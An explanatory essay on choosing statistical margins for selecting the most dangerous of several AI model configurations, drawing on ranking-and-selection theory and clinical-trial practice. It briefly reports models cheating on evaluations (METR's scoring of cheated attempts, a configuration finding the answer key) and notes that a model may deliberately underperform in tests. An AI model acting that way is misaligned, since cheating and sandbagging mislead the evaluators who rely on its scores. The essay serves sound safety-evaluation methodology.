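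The true mean also depends on the mix of tasks. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) analysed human preferences between pairs of models and found that the ranking changed with the length and subject of the prompt. They calculated a range of possible ranks for each model. Many differences in rank were too small to confirm from the data, so they left the order open in those cases, much as Gupta's procedure returns several systems.

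### Success-or-failure scores

An average of success-or-failure scores is roughly normally distributed if it includes enough successes and failures. A few dozen attempts are enough when the success rate is near 50%, but many more are needed when it is 5%. Xie and colleagues treat batch averages as normal even when a batch contains only two tasks and its average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The approximation improves as batches accumulate, as it does when people running simulations average long blocks of output for Kim and Nelson's procedures.

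Equal variances are a less realistic assumption. A pass-or-fail score with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), so models with different success rates generally have different variances. The variance is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.0475 at 95%. Xie and colleagues avoid estimating the variances by using the maximum, 0.25, which is also a safe value for Bechhofer's formula.

### Six successes in ten against three in ten

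The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that one model completed an attack on a simulated computer network in 6 of 10 runs and another completed it in 3 of 10.

For two systems and 95% confidence, Bechhofer's h is 1.645. With ten runs each and a standard deviation of at most 0.5, the margin is

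1.645 × 0.5 × √(2/10) = 0.37

Ten runs per model therefore give 95% confidence of picking the better model only if the true success rates differ by at least about 37 percentage points. The normal approximation is rough for ten runs, but a more exact calculation would not change the conclusion much. The observed gap was 30 points, and the true gap could be much smaller. Even if both models had a true success rate of 45%, one would lead the other by three or more successes in about 26% of such experiments.

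Fabian's stronger version of the guarantee subtracts the observed lead from the margin, so with 95% confidence, the model with six successes is at most about 7 points worse than the other. Detecting smaller leads requires many more runs.

| Margin (percentage points) | Runs of each model |
|---|---|
| 37 | 10 |
| 30 | 16 |
| 10 | 136 |
| 5 | 542 |

All these runs would use the same simulated network, so they would show which model is better at attacking that network, but not which is better at attacking networks in general. The evaluator needs more networks to learn that, for the same reason that ten runs of the same 15 tasks give less information than one run of 150 tasks.

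### Errors that more runs do not reduce

Many evaluations use a language model to grade answers because it is much cheaper than a person. Ao and colleagues give example costs of $0.01 for an automated grade and $0.20 for a human review. If the automated judge overrates some configurations, collecting more grades makes their average scores more precise but does not correct the error. Ao and colleagues prove that if this bias has no limit, two situations can produce identical automated grades but have different best systems. Any method that relies only on those grades must choose the wrong system at least half the time in one of the two situations.

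They therefore have people check some of the answers. Checking only the suspicious ones creates another bias. Suppose half of a configuration's answers get 20 points from the judge and 10 from a human expert, and the other half get 80 from the judge and 70 from the expert. The true mean is 40. If the laboratory checks 50% of the low-scoring answers and 10% of the high-scoring ones, the checked answers average only 20, however many it checks.

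The remedy is to record each answer's probability of being checked and weight the result by the inverse of that probability. A checked low-scoring answer then counts twice and a checked high-scoring one ten times. In the example, the weighted average of the expert's score minus the judge's is −10 points, and adding this to the judge's average of 50 gives the correct 40. PULSE uses the same kind of correction for its predicted scores. In both methods, every answer or task must have some chance of selection, because the error on any that are never checked would otherwise remain unknown.

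Ao and colleagues keep sampling until the leading configuration's confidence interval lies above all the others. The intervals stay valid however often the user looks at the results, but they are very wide when checks are rare. They are much wider than most cases need because the proof has to cover every permitted way of choosing answers to check. With five configurations, 95% confidence and a minimum checking rate of 10%, the formula would require about 5 million answers from each of two configurations to separate means 5 points apart on the 100-point scale, or about $150,000 per configuration at the example costs.

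The March 2026 version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* includes a case study in which the alternatives are language models. Each model's true mean is its win rate against the others, as judged by human experts, and GPT-4 had the highest.

Human checks help only when the evaluators have decided what should count as a success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put one model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

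The same could happen in the running example. Suppose configuration E finds the answer key in 10% of its attempts and gets 100 points each time. If the laboratory scores those attempts as zero instead, E's mean falls by 10 points, which is twice the margin. Another configuration may then have the highest mean. With 15,000 measurements instead of 150, the laboratory would know both versions of E's mean more precisely, but they would still be 10 points apart.

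## How margins are chosen in clinical trials and simulation studies

A scoring rule that moves configuration E by 10 points matters because the example assumes a margin of 5 points. Every procedure above also takes the margin, δ, as given. It is usually defined as the smallest difference worth detecting, but that definition doesn't provide a way to find it. Solving Bechhofer's formula for δ from a budget gives the smallest lead the laboratory can detect with that budget, which may be much larger than the smallest lead that matters.

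Clinical trial designers have to justify similar numbers to funders and regulators, and they have developed three ways to do this. Simulation researchers have proposed a fourth, which starts from costs.

### Asking which difference matters

A trial that tests whether one treatment is better than another needs a target difference, the difference in outcome that the trial should reliably detect. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, give ten recommendations based on literature reviews, two rounds of consultation and a workshop. Their main principle is that patients, health professionals, regulators or funders should regard the target difference as important. This is obvious for deaths and other serious events, but for any other outcome the researchers have to argue that the difference is important.

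The guidance covers seven methods.

| Method | What the researchers do | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Link changes in the score to a judgement that patients or clinicians find easier to make | Preferred for an important difference |
| Opinion-seeking | Question a panel, survey a professional or patient body, or interview individuals | Preferred for an important difference, recommended for a realistic one |
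| Review of evidence | Take the difference from earlier studies | Recommended for a realistic difference |
| Health economic | Weigh the health gain against its cost | No specific advice |
| Standardised effect size | Use a conventional number of standard deviations, such as 0.5 for a "medium" effect | Last resort |
| Pilot study | Run a small preliminary trial | Usually too small to show a realistic difference |
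| Distribution | Use a value larger than the imprecision of the measurement | Not to be used |

Suppose researchers measure pain from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. To anchor the scale, they also ask patients whether they feel better after treatment. If patients who feel a little better have improved by 10 points more than those who feel no change, 10 points is a reasonable target difference. A standard trial needs 63 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the two-sided 5% level. With a target difference of 5 points, it would need 252 per arm. Cook, Julious and Sones (2019) warn in *Practical help for specifying the target difference in sample size calculations* that halving the target difference roughly quadruples the sample.

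The distribution method fails because a score's imprecision shows how small a change the score can detect, but not whether anyone cares about that change. The same objection applies to an indifference-zone margin set at, say, a quarter of a standard deviation.

The guidance also distinguishes an important difference from a realistic one, which is the difference the evidence suggests the treatment will produce. Researchers may plan for a difference larger than the smallest important one if the larger one is realistic. The trial can then be smaller, but it is less likely to detect an effect if the treatment does less than they hoped. If a difference of 5 points matters to patients but the researchers plan for 10, their 63 patients per arm give only a 29% chance of detecting a true difference of 5. A user who sets δ to the lead they expect to find takes the same risk.

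Cook and colleagues note that many trial reports suggest a less principled choice, based on convenience or the research budget. According to the 2019 document, surveys of researchers give a better picture of practice than the reports do, so part of the problem may be poor reporting.

### Deciding how much of a known benefit may be lost

A non-inferiority trial is designed to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. Researchers use this design mainly when an effective treatment exists and giving seriously ill patients a placebo would be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to define "not much worse" in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

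Researchers first estimate M1, the entire effect of the established drug compared with placebo. They usually take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval from earlier trials, to avoid overstating the effect. They then choose M2, the largest part of that effect that patients could acceptably lose. M2 can't exceed M1, because a drug that lost the whole effect would be no better than a placebo. The trial succeeds if the upper confidence limit for the new drug's shortfall is below M2.

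The FDA illustrates the steps with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the established drug streptokinase had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points, which became M1. On clinical grounds, a new drug was allowed to lose no more than half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in mortality of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

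For later drugs of this type, the agency switched from percentage points to ratios. Mortality without the drugs was falling as general care improved, so the same proportional benefit saved fewer lives per hundred patients, and a fixed M1 of 2.1 points would have become too large. Tenecteplase was compared with an established drug that reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo. Keeping half that benefit meant a risk of at most 0.89 of the placebo risk, so the new drug's mortality could be up to 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times that of the established one. The trial's upper limit for this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved tenecteplase too.

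M1 comes from data, but it assumes that the established drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials, which researchers cannot check without a placebo group. Researchers can inflate M1 by leaving out an earlier trial that found no effect, or by searching through several outcomes for the one with the largest effect. Carelessness also helps a bad drug pass a trial meant to rule out a difference, because missed doses and poor measurement make the two treatments look more alike. The same errors make it harder for a trial to show that a difference exists.

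Choosing M2 is a matter of judgement, influenced by practical limits. Half of M1 has become the usual choice in trials of heart drugs. The FDA acknowledges that a stricter choice might be clinically reasonable but would usually make the trial too large to run. For antibiotics, which have large effects, researchers commonly allow a loss of 10 to 15 percentage points. The FDA accepts a wider margin if the new drug has fewer side effects, and generally expects a narrower one if treatment failure means death or irreversible harm. Drug companies had complained that the FDA's 2010 draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", but Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version contained no new definition.

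M2 corresponds to δ in the good-selection guarantee, while the target difference in the DELTA2 guidance is closer to δ in the correct-selection guarantee. A user who applies the FDA's method to a selection problem needs an equivalent of the placebo as a baseline for measuring how much could be lost.

### Treating close results as equivalent

Some cancer trials compare several promising treatments to choose one for further study. Researchers often pick the treatment with the highest response rate, even if it leads by a single patient and has worse side effects. Dehbi and Hackshaw (2020), in *Sample size calculation in randomised phase II selection trials*, promote an alternative that Sargent and Goldberg proposed in 2001. The investigators agree beforehand on a margin of practical equivalence, d. If one treatment's observed response rate is higher by more than d, they pick it. Otherwise they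 choose on other grounds, such as side effects, quality of life or cost.

With d at 2.5 percentage points, the investigators would choose on effectiveness alone if the observed rates were 22% and 15%, but would use the other criteria if they were 15% and 16%. The margin d applies to observed rates, whereas δ in the indifference-zone procedures applies to true means. The trial needs a margin of each kind, because the sample size also depends on the true difference that the investigators want to find.

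To calculate the sample size, Dehbi and Hackshaw assume that the other criteria are unrelated to effectiveness, so that they favour the better of two treatments half the time. The probability of picking the more effective treatment is then

P(its observed rate is higher by more than d) + ½ × P(the observed rates are within d)

The next table gives the number of patients per arm for two treatments whose true response rates differ by 10 percentage points.

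| True response rates | d = 2.5, 80% probability | d = 2.5, 85% probability | d = 5, 80% probability | d = 5, 85% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 19 | 28 | 19 | 35 |
| 30% and 20% | 27 | 46 | 32 | 54 |
| 40% and 30% | 33 | 53 | 37 | 59 |
| 50% and 40% | 36 | 57 | 39 | 73 |

In such small trials, the margin can be smaller than the difference one patient makes. With 19 patients per arm, one patient accounts for 5.3 percentage points, so a margin of 5 points covers only exact ties. For the same reason, every design in the first column treats only exact ties as equivalent. Investigators who choose a margin of 2.5 points and 36 patients per arm therefore gain almost no flexibility.

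Selection trials are much smaller than conventional ones because they do not limit false claims of a difference. InterAACT, a trial in a rare anal cancer, compared two drug combinations with assumed response rates of 40% and 50%. A pick-the-winner design with an 80% chance of choosing the better one needs 36 patients per arm, which is also the figure from Bechhofer's formula. With a 5-point margin of practical equivalence it needs 39. A conventional trial needs 388 per arm. (Dehbi and Hackshaw quote 388 patients without saying that the figure is per arm, but the standard formula shows that it is.)

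The 80% also depends on the assumption that, when results fall within the margin, the other criteria favour the more effective treatment half the time. With 39 patients per arm, the more effective treatment leads by more than the margin in about 71% of trials, the less effective one does so in 11%, and the remaining 18% fall within the margin. If the more effective treatment is also more toxic, the investigators may always choose the less toxic one when results are close, which lowers their chance of picking the more effective treatment from 80% to 71%. They may find this acceptable, but they should decide so in advance. In COSMIC, a leukaemia trial, a difference of fewer than three responses was considered ambiguous, and the protocol referred to alternative criteria without specifying them.

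In *Sample Size Calculation in Dose Optimization Trials*, Dehbi, Devlins and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to trials that test whether a lower dose of an approved drug works nearly as well. Their example is cabazitaxel, a prostate cancer drug whose approved dose had raised median survival from 12.7 to 15.1 months. They set the margin at 10% of 15.1 months, or about 1.5 months, and compare the observed difference, rather than a confidence limit, with that margin. This requires 600 patients, half as many as the actual non-inferiority trial, PROSELICA.

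The smaller sample requires a much weaker standard. The proposed margin allows a loss of 1.5 months, more than 60% of the drug's 2.4-month benefit, whereas PROSELICA required the lower dose to keep at least half. A dose with a true loss of 1.5 months would also pass about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. PROSELICA found a difference of 1.1 months, which is within the proposed margin, but Dehbi and colleagues chose that margin after the result was known.

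### Letting costs set the precision

The DELTA2 guidance mentions one approach that needs no target difference, which is to compare the value of each additional observation with its cost. Chick and colleagues develop this idea for ranking and selection. In their simplest case, one alternative has a known mean of zero, and the other has an unknown mean θ and a known standard deviation σ. The user takes n observations of the second alternative at a cost of c each, and picks it if the sample mean is at least zero.

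The expected total cost is

R(n, θ) = cn + |θ| × Φ(−|θ|√n/σ)

The first term is the cost of sampling. The second is the loss from a wrong pick, |θ|, multiplied by its probability, where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Since θ is unknown, the user plans for the value that makes the expected loss largest. This is neither a tiny gap, for which a mistake costs little, nor a huge one, for which a mistake almost never happens. To find it, let z = |θ|√n/σ, so that the expected loss becomes

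(σ/√n) × zΦ(−z)

The quantity zΦ(−z) is largest at z = 0.752, where it equals 0.170. The worst-case total is therefore cn + 0.170σ/√n, and the sample size that minimises it is

n = (0.170σ/2c)^(2/3)

In the paper's example, σ is 100,000 and c is 1. If the unit is a dollar, the formula gives 416 observations.

| Observations | Sampling cost | Largest expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $1,700 | $1,800 |
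| 416 | $416 | $833 | $1,249 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $537 | $1,537 |
| 6,764 | $6,764 | $207 | $6,971 |

The last row gives the sample size that a conventional design would use for 95% confidence and a margin of $2,000. That design costs more than five times as much as the best one, because most of its observations cost more than the losses they prevent.

With 416 observations, the expected loss is largest when the true gap is about $3,700. At that gap, the user picks the wrong alternative 22.6% of the time. The user doesn't specify this gap or this error rate, since both follow from the costs. At a gap of $10,000, the error rate is 2%.

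Chick and colleagues also let the user exclude gaps below a margin. With a margin of $2,000 and observations at $1 each, excluding them doesn't change the sample size, because the worst gap is already larger than the margin. The margin affects the sample size only if an observation costs less than 16 cents. At 12.5 cents, the best sample size is about 1,900 observations, which gives a 19% error rate at a gap of $2,000. The error rate falls to 5% when an observation costs about 2.5 cents. A user who requires 95% confidence at that margin is therefore acting as if observations cost about 2.5 cents.

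Unlike a margin, this calculation requires the cost of sampling and the loss from a wrong pick to be measured in the same unit. A firm that simulates production plans can measure both in money. In medicine, Chick and colleagues suggest putting a monetary value on years of healthy life, as NICE, the UK's health technology assessor, does. Researchers can also count patients, weighing those who receive the worse treatment during the trial against those who would receive it later if the trial led to the wrong choice.

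The exchange rate may be hard to agree on, but it affects the sample size less than a margin does. Doubling the value of each unit of loss increases the sample by 59%, while halving δ quadruples it. If σ doubles, a design with a fixed margin takes four times as many observations, but the cost-based design takes only 59% more, because each observation gives less information for the same cost.

For several systems with unknown variances, Chick and colleagues use a two-stage rule of the same form as Rinott's, with a total sample of g²Sᵢ² for system i. Rinott's procedure sets g to h/δ, while in theirs the user chooses g to minimise an upper bound on the total cost. This bound is infinite if the variances can be arbitrarily large, so the user must either set an upper limit on them or rely on first-stage estimates and give up the guarantee. In simulations with five systems, relying on the estimates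 worked about as well as knowing the variances.

The cost-based rules performed best relative to Rinott's procedure when observations were expensive, but no procedure had the lowest total cost in every case. A sequential version that stops when the next observation no longer seems worth its cost sometimes stopped too early. When observations were very cheap, its total cost could be higher than that of the Kim–Nelson procedure, which doesn't account for costs.

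### Who decides, and how the choice can be abused

| Approach | What the user must know | Who decides | How someone can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target difference | What patients or clinicians consider important | Researchers, after consulting those affected | Start from an affordable sample and call the resulting difference important |
| Non-inferiority margin | The established treatment's effect, and whether it still holds | Drug companies and regulators, on clinical advice | Overstate the past effect, or allow too much of it to be lost |
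| Practical equivalence | Likely response rates, and which other criteria matter | The trial's investigators | Choose the other criteria after seeing the results |
| Cost | The price of an observation and the value of a unit of loss | Whoever can put a price on both | Undervalue the loss, or leave out people who would bear it |

A larger target difference or non-inferiority margin makes a trial cheaper, so a sponsor with a limited budget has a reason to exaggerate either one. Exaggerating the target difference makes the trial more likely to miss a useful treatment, while exaggerating the non-inferiority margin makes it easier for a worse drug to reach patients. With practical equivalence, a larger margin requires more patients but gives investigators more freedom to choose the treatment they prefer. In the cost-based approach, a sponsor who pays for the observations but does not bear the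 loss has a reason to undervalue it.

Requiring researchers to put their choice in writing before the trial starts makes some of these abuses harder. The FDA expects sponsors to specify the non-inferiority margin in advance. Cook and colleagues go further, saying that the protocol should state whether the target difference is important or realistic, explain how the researchers arrived at it, and show how the sample size would change under other assumptions. Readers can then see whether the researchers based the target difference on patients' needs or on the budget.

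## Choosing the margin to find the most dangerous AI system

A factory loses only a little profit if it picks a production plan within δ of the best, but a laboratory that picks a configuration within δ of the most dangerous may leave a more dangerous one unexamined. How much missing the more dangerous one matters depends on how the laboratory uses its pick, so a margin that suits one purpose can be too wide for another.

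The laboratory might use its pick in three ways. It could run an expensive follow-up study on the picked configuration alone and clear all five if the result is reassuring. It could give that configuration its few available days of expert testing, without drawing any conclusion about the others. Or it could put stricter safeguards on that configuration and release the others with standard ones.

### Clearing all five on the strength of one

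Suppose the laboratory will release the model only if every configuration's true mean is at most 60 points. The laboratory picks configuration E, has experts grade a fresh set of E's attempts, and computes U, an upper confidence bound for E's true mean. In repeated studies, U would fall below E's true mean at most a fraction β of the time.

If only E mattered, the laboratory could clear it whenever U was at most 60. But another configuration may be more dangerous. After a good selection, the top configuration's mean is less than δ above the picked one's, so if U is also high enough,

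μₖ < μ_K + δ ≤ U + δ

where k is the top configuration and K the picked one. The laboratory can therefore clear all five only if U + δ is at most 60. The distance between U and the threshold is the headroom, and δ has to fit inside it. If U is 52, the headroom is 8 points and a margin of 5 fits. If U is 57, the laboratory can clear E but not the other four, even though E had the highest scores.

This reasoning fails if the selection is bad or if U is too low. By the Bonferroni inequality, the probability of either error is at most α + β, so 95% confidence in each step gives only 90% confidence in the clearance. To have 95% confidence overall, the laboratory could allow a 2.5% probability of each error. The selection would then require about 190 measurements of each configuration instead of 150.

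The correct-selection guarantee is not enough here, because the laboratory can't check that the top configuration leads by δ. Suppose two of the five configurations tie at 65 points, above the threshold. The artificial procedure that Eckman and Henderson constructed could still select one at 40, and the laboratory could clear all five after following up only that one. A laboratory that wants to clear configurations it has not followed up should use a procedure with a proven good-selection guarantee, such as Bechhofer's or Rinott's.

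### Dividing the headroom in advance

The laboratory has to choose δ before it knows U. Suppose it expects the top configuration to be at about 50 points, 10 points below the threshold. Those 10 points have to cover both δ and e, the allowance for error that the follow-up study adds to the average grade to get U. A smaller δ requires more measurements for the selection, and a smaller e requires more expert grades.

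If an expert-graded measurement costs g times as much as an automated one, the total cost in automated measurements is

2kh²σ²/δ² + gz²σ²/e²

where h is Bechhofer's constant for the chosen α and z is the normal quantile for the chosen β. With δ + e fixed, the total is smallest when

δ/e = (2kh²/(gz²))^(1/3)

With g = 20 and 2.5% for each error, the best division is about 4.8 points for δ and 5.2 for e, which requires the equivalent of about 2,200 automated measurements in total. A δ of 2 points would require about 6,500, and a δ of 8 points about 8,100.

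However, the laboratory should not plan to use all 10 points. U varies from study to study, so if E's true mean were exactly 50, this plan would fail to clear the configurations about half the time, even though they were safe.

A clear lead in the selection stage can leave more headroom. If E finishes 3 points ahead of D, Fabian's stronger guarantee lets the laboratory add only 2 points to U instead of 5.

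The calculation assumes that both stages measure the same thing. If the follow-up study measures how much the model helps a novice, the laboratory has to know how the two scales are related. For example, if each point of difference on the automated score corresponds to at most two points in the follow-up, a margin of 5 uses up 10 points of headroom. If the two measures can rank the configurations differently, no choice of δ justifies clearing the unselected ones.

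### Bounding the worst case without naming it

If the automated score is the one that matters for release, the laboratory doesn't have to select a configuration at all. It can compute an upper bound for each one,

Uᵢ = X̄ᵢ + zσ/√n

and compare the highest bound with the threshold. The top configuration's own bound is at least as high as its true mean with probability 1 − α, and the highest of the five bounds can't be lower than that one. The highest bound therefore covers the worst case with probability at least 1 − α. Only one bound has to hold, so z needs no correction for the number of configurations, even though the laboratory doesn't know which one is on top.

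If the laboratory measures each configuration 150 times and the highest sample mean is 44, it can say with 95% confidence that no configuration's true mean exceeds 46.7. If a bound 5 points above the highest sample mean is tight enough, the laboratory needs only 44 measurements of each configuration, rather than the 150 that selection requires.

The saving is smaller in practice when there are many configurations, because the highest sample mean is then likely to be too high by chance. With 44 measurements each, the highest sample mean among five equally dangerous configurations would average 3.5 points above the true mean, and the highest among 100 would average 7.6 points above it. After adding the allowance of 5 points, a laboratory with 100 such configurations would get a bound about 12.5 points too high on average, and could fail to clear configurations that are well below the threshold.

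Bounding is better when the laboratory only needs to know whether anything exceeds a threshold on the score it already has. Bounding can't show which configuration to study further, so selection is still useful when the next step takes too many resources to repeat for all five.

### Following up every possible leader

An option between these two approaches is to use Gupta's subset selection, which picks out a subset of configurations that might be the top one, and follow up every configuration in it. If all the upper bounds for the subset are below the threshold, the laboratory can clear the remaining configurations as well. The subset contains the top configuration with probability at least 1 − α, and that configuration's bound holds with probability at least 1 − β. The total error probability is again at most α + β, but the laboratory no longer has to leave a margin of δ below the threshold.

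In the earlier example with 150 measurements of each configuration, D and E remained in the subset. A second follow-up study, of D, would remove the need for a margin. In the plan above, a follow-up study takes the same resources as about 1,140 automated measurements. Narrowing the margin from 5 points to 3 would take 265 more measurements of each configuration, or 1,325 in all, so studying D as well would take slightly fewer resources and save more headroom.

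This works less well when the configurations are nearly equal, because almost all of them stay in the subset. If the laboratory can't run four or five follow-up studies but has headroom to spare, it should pick one configuration and subtract δ.

### Directing scarce expert testing

When the pick only determines which configuration the experts spend their time on, a wrong pick means they study a weaker configuration and may miss something the strongest one can do. It doesn't mean that any configuration is declared safe. Since all five configurations use the same model, part of what the experts learn about D may also apply to E.

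The cost-based approach of Chick and colleagues suits this case, provided the laboratory can put a value v on each point by which the picked configuration falls short. If the four rivals are equally far behind the top configuration, the expected shortfall under Bechhofer's procedure is at most about 0.53σ/√n, whatever the size of the gap. Adding the cost of the measurements, at c each, and minimising the total gives

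n = (0.53σv/(2kc))^(2/3)

Suppose a measurement costs $2 and the laboratory puts the cost of each point of shortfall at $100,000. The best sample size is about 1,400 measurements of each configuration, which corresponds to a margin of 1.6 points at 95% confidence. A laboratory that chooses a margin of 5 points, with 150 measurements of each configuration, is acting as if a point of shortfall cost only about $3,500.

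The $100,000 figure is hard to justify, but the calculation shows what a margin implies. A laboratory that would pay its experts $50,000 for a week's testing probably doesn't think missing the top configuration by 5 points costs less than $20,000.

The laboratory could also set a limit on the expected shortfall. Chick and colleagues cite two procedures by Chick and Wu (2005), each with two stages, that guarantee such a limit in the frequentist sense. This would suit a laboratory that tests new models every few months and cares about the average result over many selections. A low average may offer little reassurance about a single decision with severe consequences.

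### Putting stricter safeguards on one configuration

Stricter safeguards cost money, so developers have a reason to limit them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% in compute overhead. But selecting the most dangerous configuration is usually the wrong way to decide which configurations need safeguards.

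Suppose the margin is 5 points, the standard safeguards are adequate for any configuration with a true mean of up to 42 points, and the laboratory picks one whose true mean is 44. A good selection ensures only that every other mean is below 49. Even after a correct selection, another configuration could have a mean of 43.9, and the standard safeguards would be too weak for it. The laboratory could be sure that the other four were below 42 only if the picked one was at 37 or lower, and then the picked one would not need stricter safeguards either.

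The laboratory should instead compare each configuration with the threshold. Several configurations could be above it, so several upper bounds may have to hold at once, unlike in the worst-case calculation. Allowing a 1% chance of error for each of the five configurations keeps the total chance of error within 5%. With 150 measurements per configuration, each upper bound is the sample mean plus 3.8 points.

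| Configuration | Sample mean | Upper bound | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 44 | 47.8 | Stricter |
| D | 41 | 44.8 | Stricter |
| B | 38 | 41.8 | Standard |
| C | 36 | 39.8 | Standard |
| A | 31 | 34.8 | Standard |

D gets stricter safeguards although its sample mean is below 42, because the laboratory can't rule out that its true mean is higher. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a decision of this kind, in which the company concluded that its model Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The threshold describes what a model can do, not how it ranks among models.

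Ranking is appropriate when the laboratory can apply stricter safeguards to only one configuration, for instance because it has too few people to review the outputs of more. Suppose people use all the configurations equally and the stricter safeguards prevent a fixed share of the harm. If the top configuration would cause ρ times as much harm as the one the laboratory picked, the laboratory gets only 1/ρ of the benefit of protecting the top one. With ρ at 1.25, it loses 20% of that benefit. This resembles the FDA's method for non-inferiority trials, with standard safeguards for all five configurations in place of the placebo. To find δ, the laboratory has to convert the share of the benefit it is willing to lose into score points.

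### Converting harm into points

Suppose expected harm doubles with every 10 points of score. A gap of δ points then multiplies harm by 2^(δ/10), and the margin for a tolerable ratio ρ is

δ = 10 × log₂ρ

For a ratio of 1.25, the margin is about 3.2 points, and Bechhofer's design requires 365 measurements of each configuration. A 5-point margin requires only 150, but it would allow the top configuration to cause 41% more harm than the one picked. The table covers other ratios at 95% confidence, with margins rounded down to a tenth of a point.

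| Tolerable harm ratio | Benefit lost, at most | Margin (points) | Measurements per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 1.3 | 2,210 |
| 1.25 | 20% | 3.2 | 365 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 5.8 | 111 |
| 2 | 50% | 10.0 | 38 |

To estimate the doubling distance, the laboratory could use the anchor method from clinical trials and ask specialists how much more harm a configuration at 50 points would cause than one at 30. If they say four times as much, harm doubles every 10 points. But if some say twice as much and others eight times, the doubling distance could be anywhere from 20 points down to 6.7. The margin for a ratio of 1.25 then ranges from 6.4 points down to 2.1, and the sample from 92 measurements of each configuration up to 847. A cautious laboratory would use the smaller margin, but it might do better to spend some of the money for measurements on narrowing the specialists' disagreement.

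If harm doubles every 10 points, a fixed margin keeps the ratio of harms constant, but not the difference. If a configuration scoring 0 causes one unit of harm, one at 20 causes 4 units and one at 25 causes 5.7, a difference of 1.7. Between 70 and 75 points, the difference is 53 units. A laboratory willing to select a configuration that causes at most 10 units less harm than the top one could use a margin of 8.4 points if the top configuration was at 45, but only 0.8 if it was at 75. The laboratory doesn't know the top configuration's mean beforehand, so it would have to plan for the highest plausible value.

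Harm may also jump at a threshold. If an attack fails unless the model can complete every stage, a 5-point difference in score could have no effect on harm over most of the scale and a very large effect near the point where the attack begins to work. No single margin works well for such a scale, and the laboratory would do better to test whether any configuration has reached the threshold.

The result depends on whether the laboratory converts the average score or each attempt's score into harm. Suppose one configuration scores 45 every time, while another scores 0 on half its attempts and 90 on the rest. Both average 45, which corresponds to 22.6 units of harm. But if harm comes from individual attempts, the second configuration averages about 257 units, more than eleven times as much. In that case, the laboratory should convert every score into harm before averaging and select on that average.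 The converted scores would be strongly skewed, so the laboratory would need larger samples for the normal approximation to be reliable.

### A lower error probability or a smaller margin

A laboratory with money for more measurements can use them to reduce α or δ. Under Bechhofer's procedure, this choice does not affect the data or which system the laboratory picks. From the same 246 measurements of each configuration, it can claim a margin of 5 points at 99% confidence, 3.9 points at 95%, or 3.3 points at 90%. But in sequential procedures such as Kim and Nelson's, α and δ also determine when systems drop out, so the laboratory has to decide which to reduce before it starts.

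If the laboratory can accept the harm that the margin allows, extra measurements are better used to lower α than to narrow the margin. When a 5-point shortfall is tolerable, the remaining risk is selecting a configuration that falls more than 5 points short of the most dangerous one. Taking 96 more measurements of each configuration cuts the permitted probability of that error from 5% to 1%, while halving the margin would take 450 more.

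When the headroom is small, a smaller margin helps more than higher confidence. If the follow-up study leaves 4 points of headroom below the threshold, the laboratory can clear the configurations with 95% confidence at a margin of 3.9, but not with 99% confidence at a margin of 5. It has to choose between these before seeing the follow-up result, or it will be tempted to pick whichever one lets it release the model.

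### What no margin covers

The guarantee covers only the configurations that the laboratory measured. If a user later writes a prompt that scores 15 points higher than E, the laboratory may have picked correctly among its five configurations and still have underestimated the danger. The scores may also be a poor guide to real hazard, and the choice of scoring rule can affect the result more than sampling error does, as it did for METR's three time horizons for one model. A model may also perform worse in tests than it could in use, either deliberately or because the testers did not bring out its full ability.

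More measurements do not reduce any of these errors. The laboratory can add a separate allowance for them, but it must base the size of that allowance on other evidence, such as how much scores rose when testers improved the prompts and tools of earlier models. If it thinks such improvements could raise any configuration's score by as much as 5 points, it should clear all five configurations only if U + δ + 5 is at most 60. With U at 52 and δ at 5, the total is 62, so it could no longer clear them.

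### The EU code on similar models

The EU has rules for a related problem, in which a developer wants to rely on an older model's safety assessment for a new one. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

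The code allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about the reference model and have no reason to expect a materially different risk scenario or a material increase in risk from the new one. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant light benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". Developers may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially increase the risk.

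To allow for measurement errors and missing information, the developer must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The code does not put a number on either margin. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, which can save the developer a lot of work.

Without a number, the amount of evidence could vary widely. Suppose a developer measures both models 50 times, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the new model is truly 5 points more dangerous, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would still find no significant difference about 65% of the time. A smaller study would miss the difference even more often, so a developer who treated a nonsignificant result as proof of similarity would benefit from running one.

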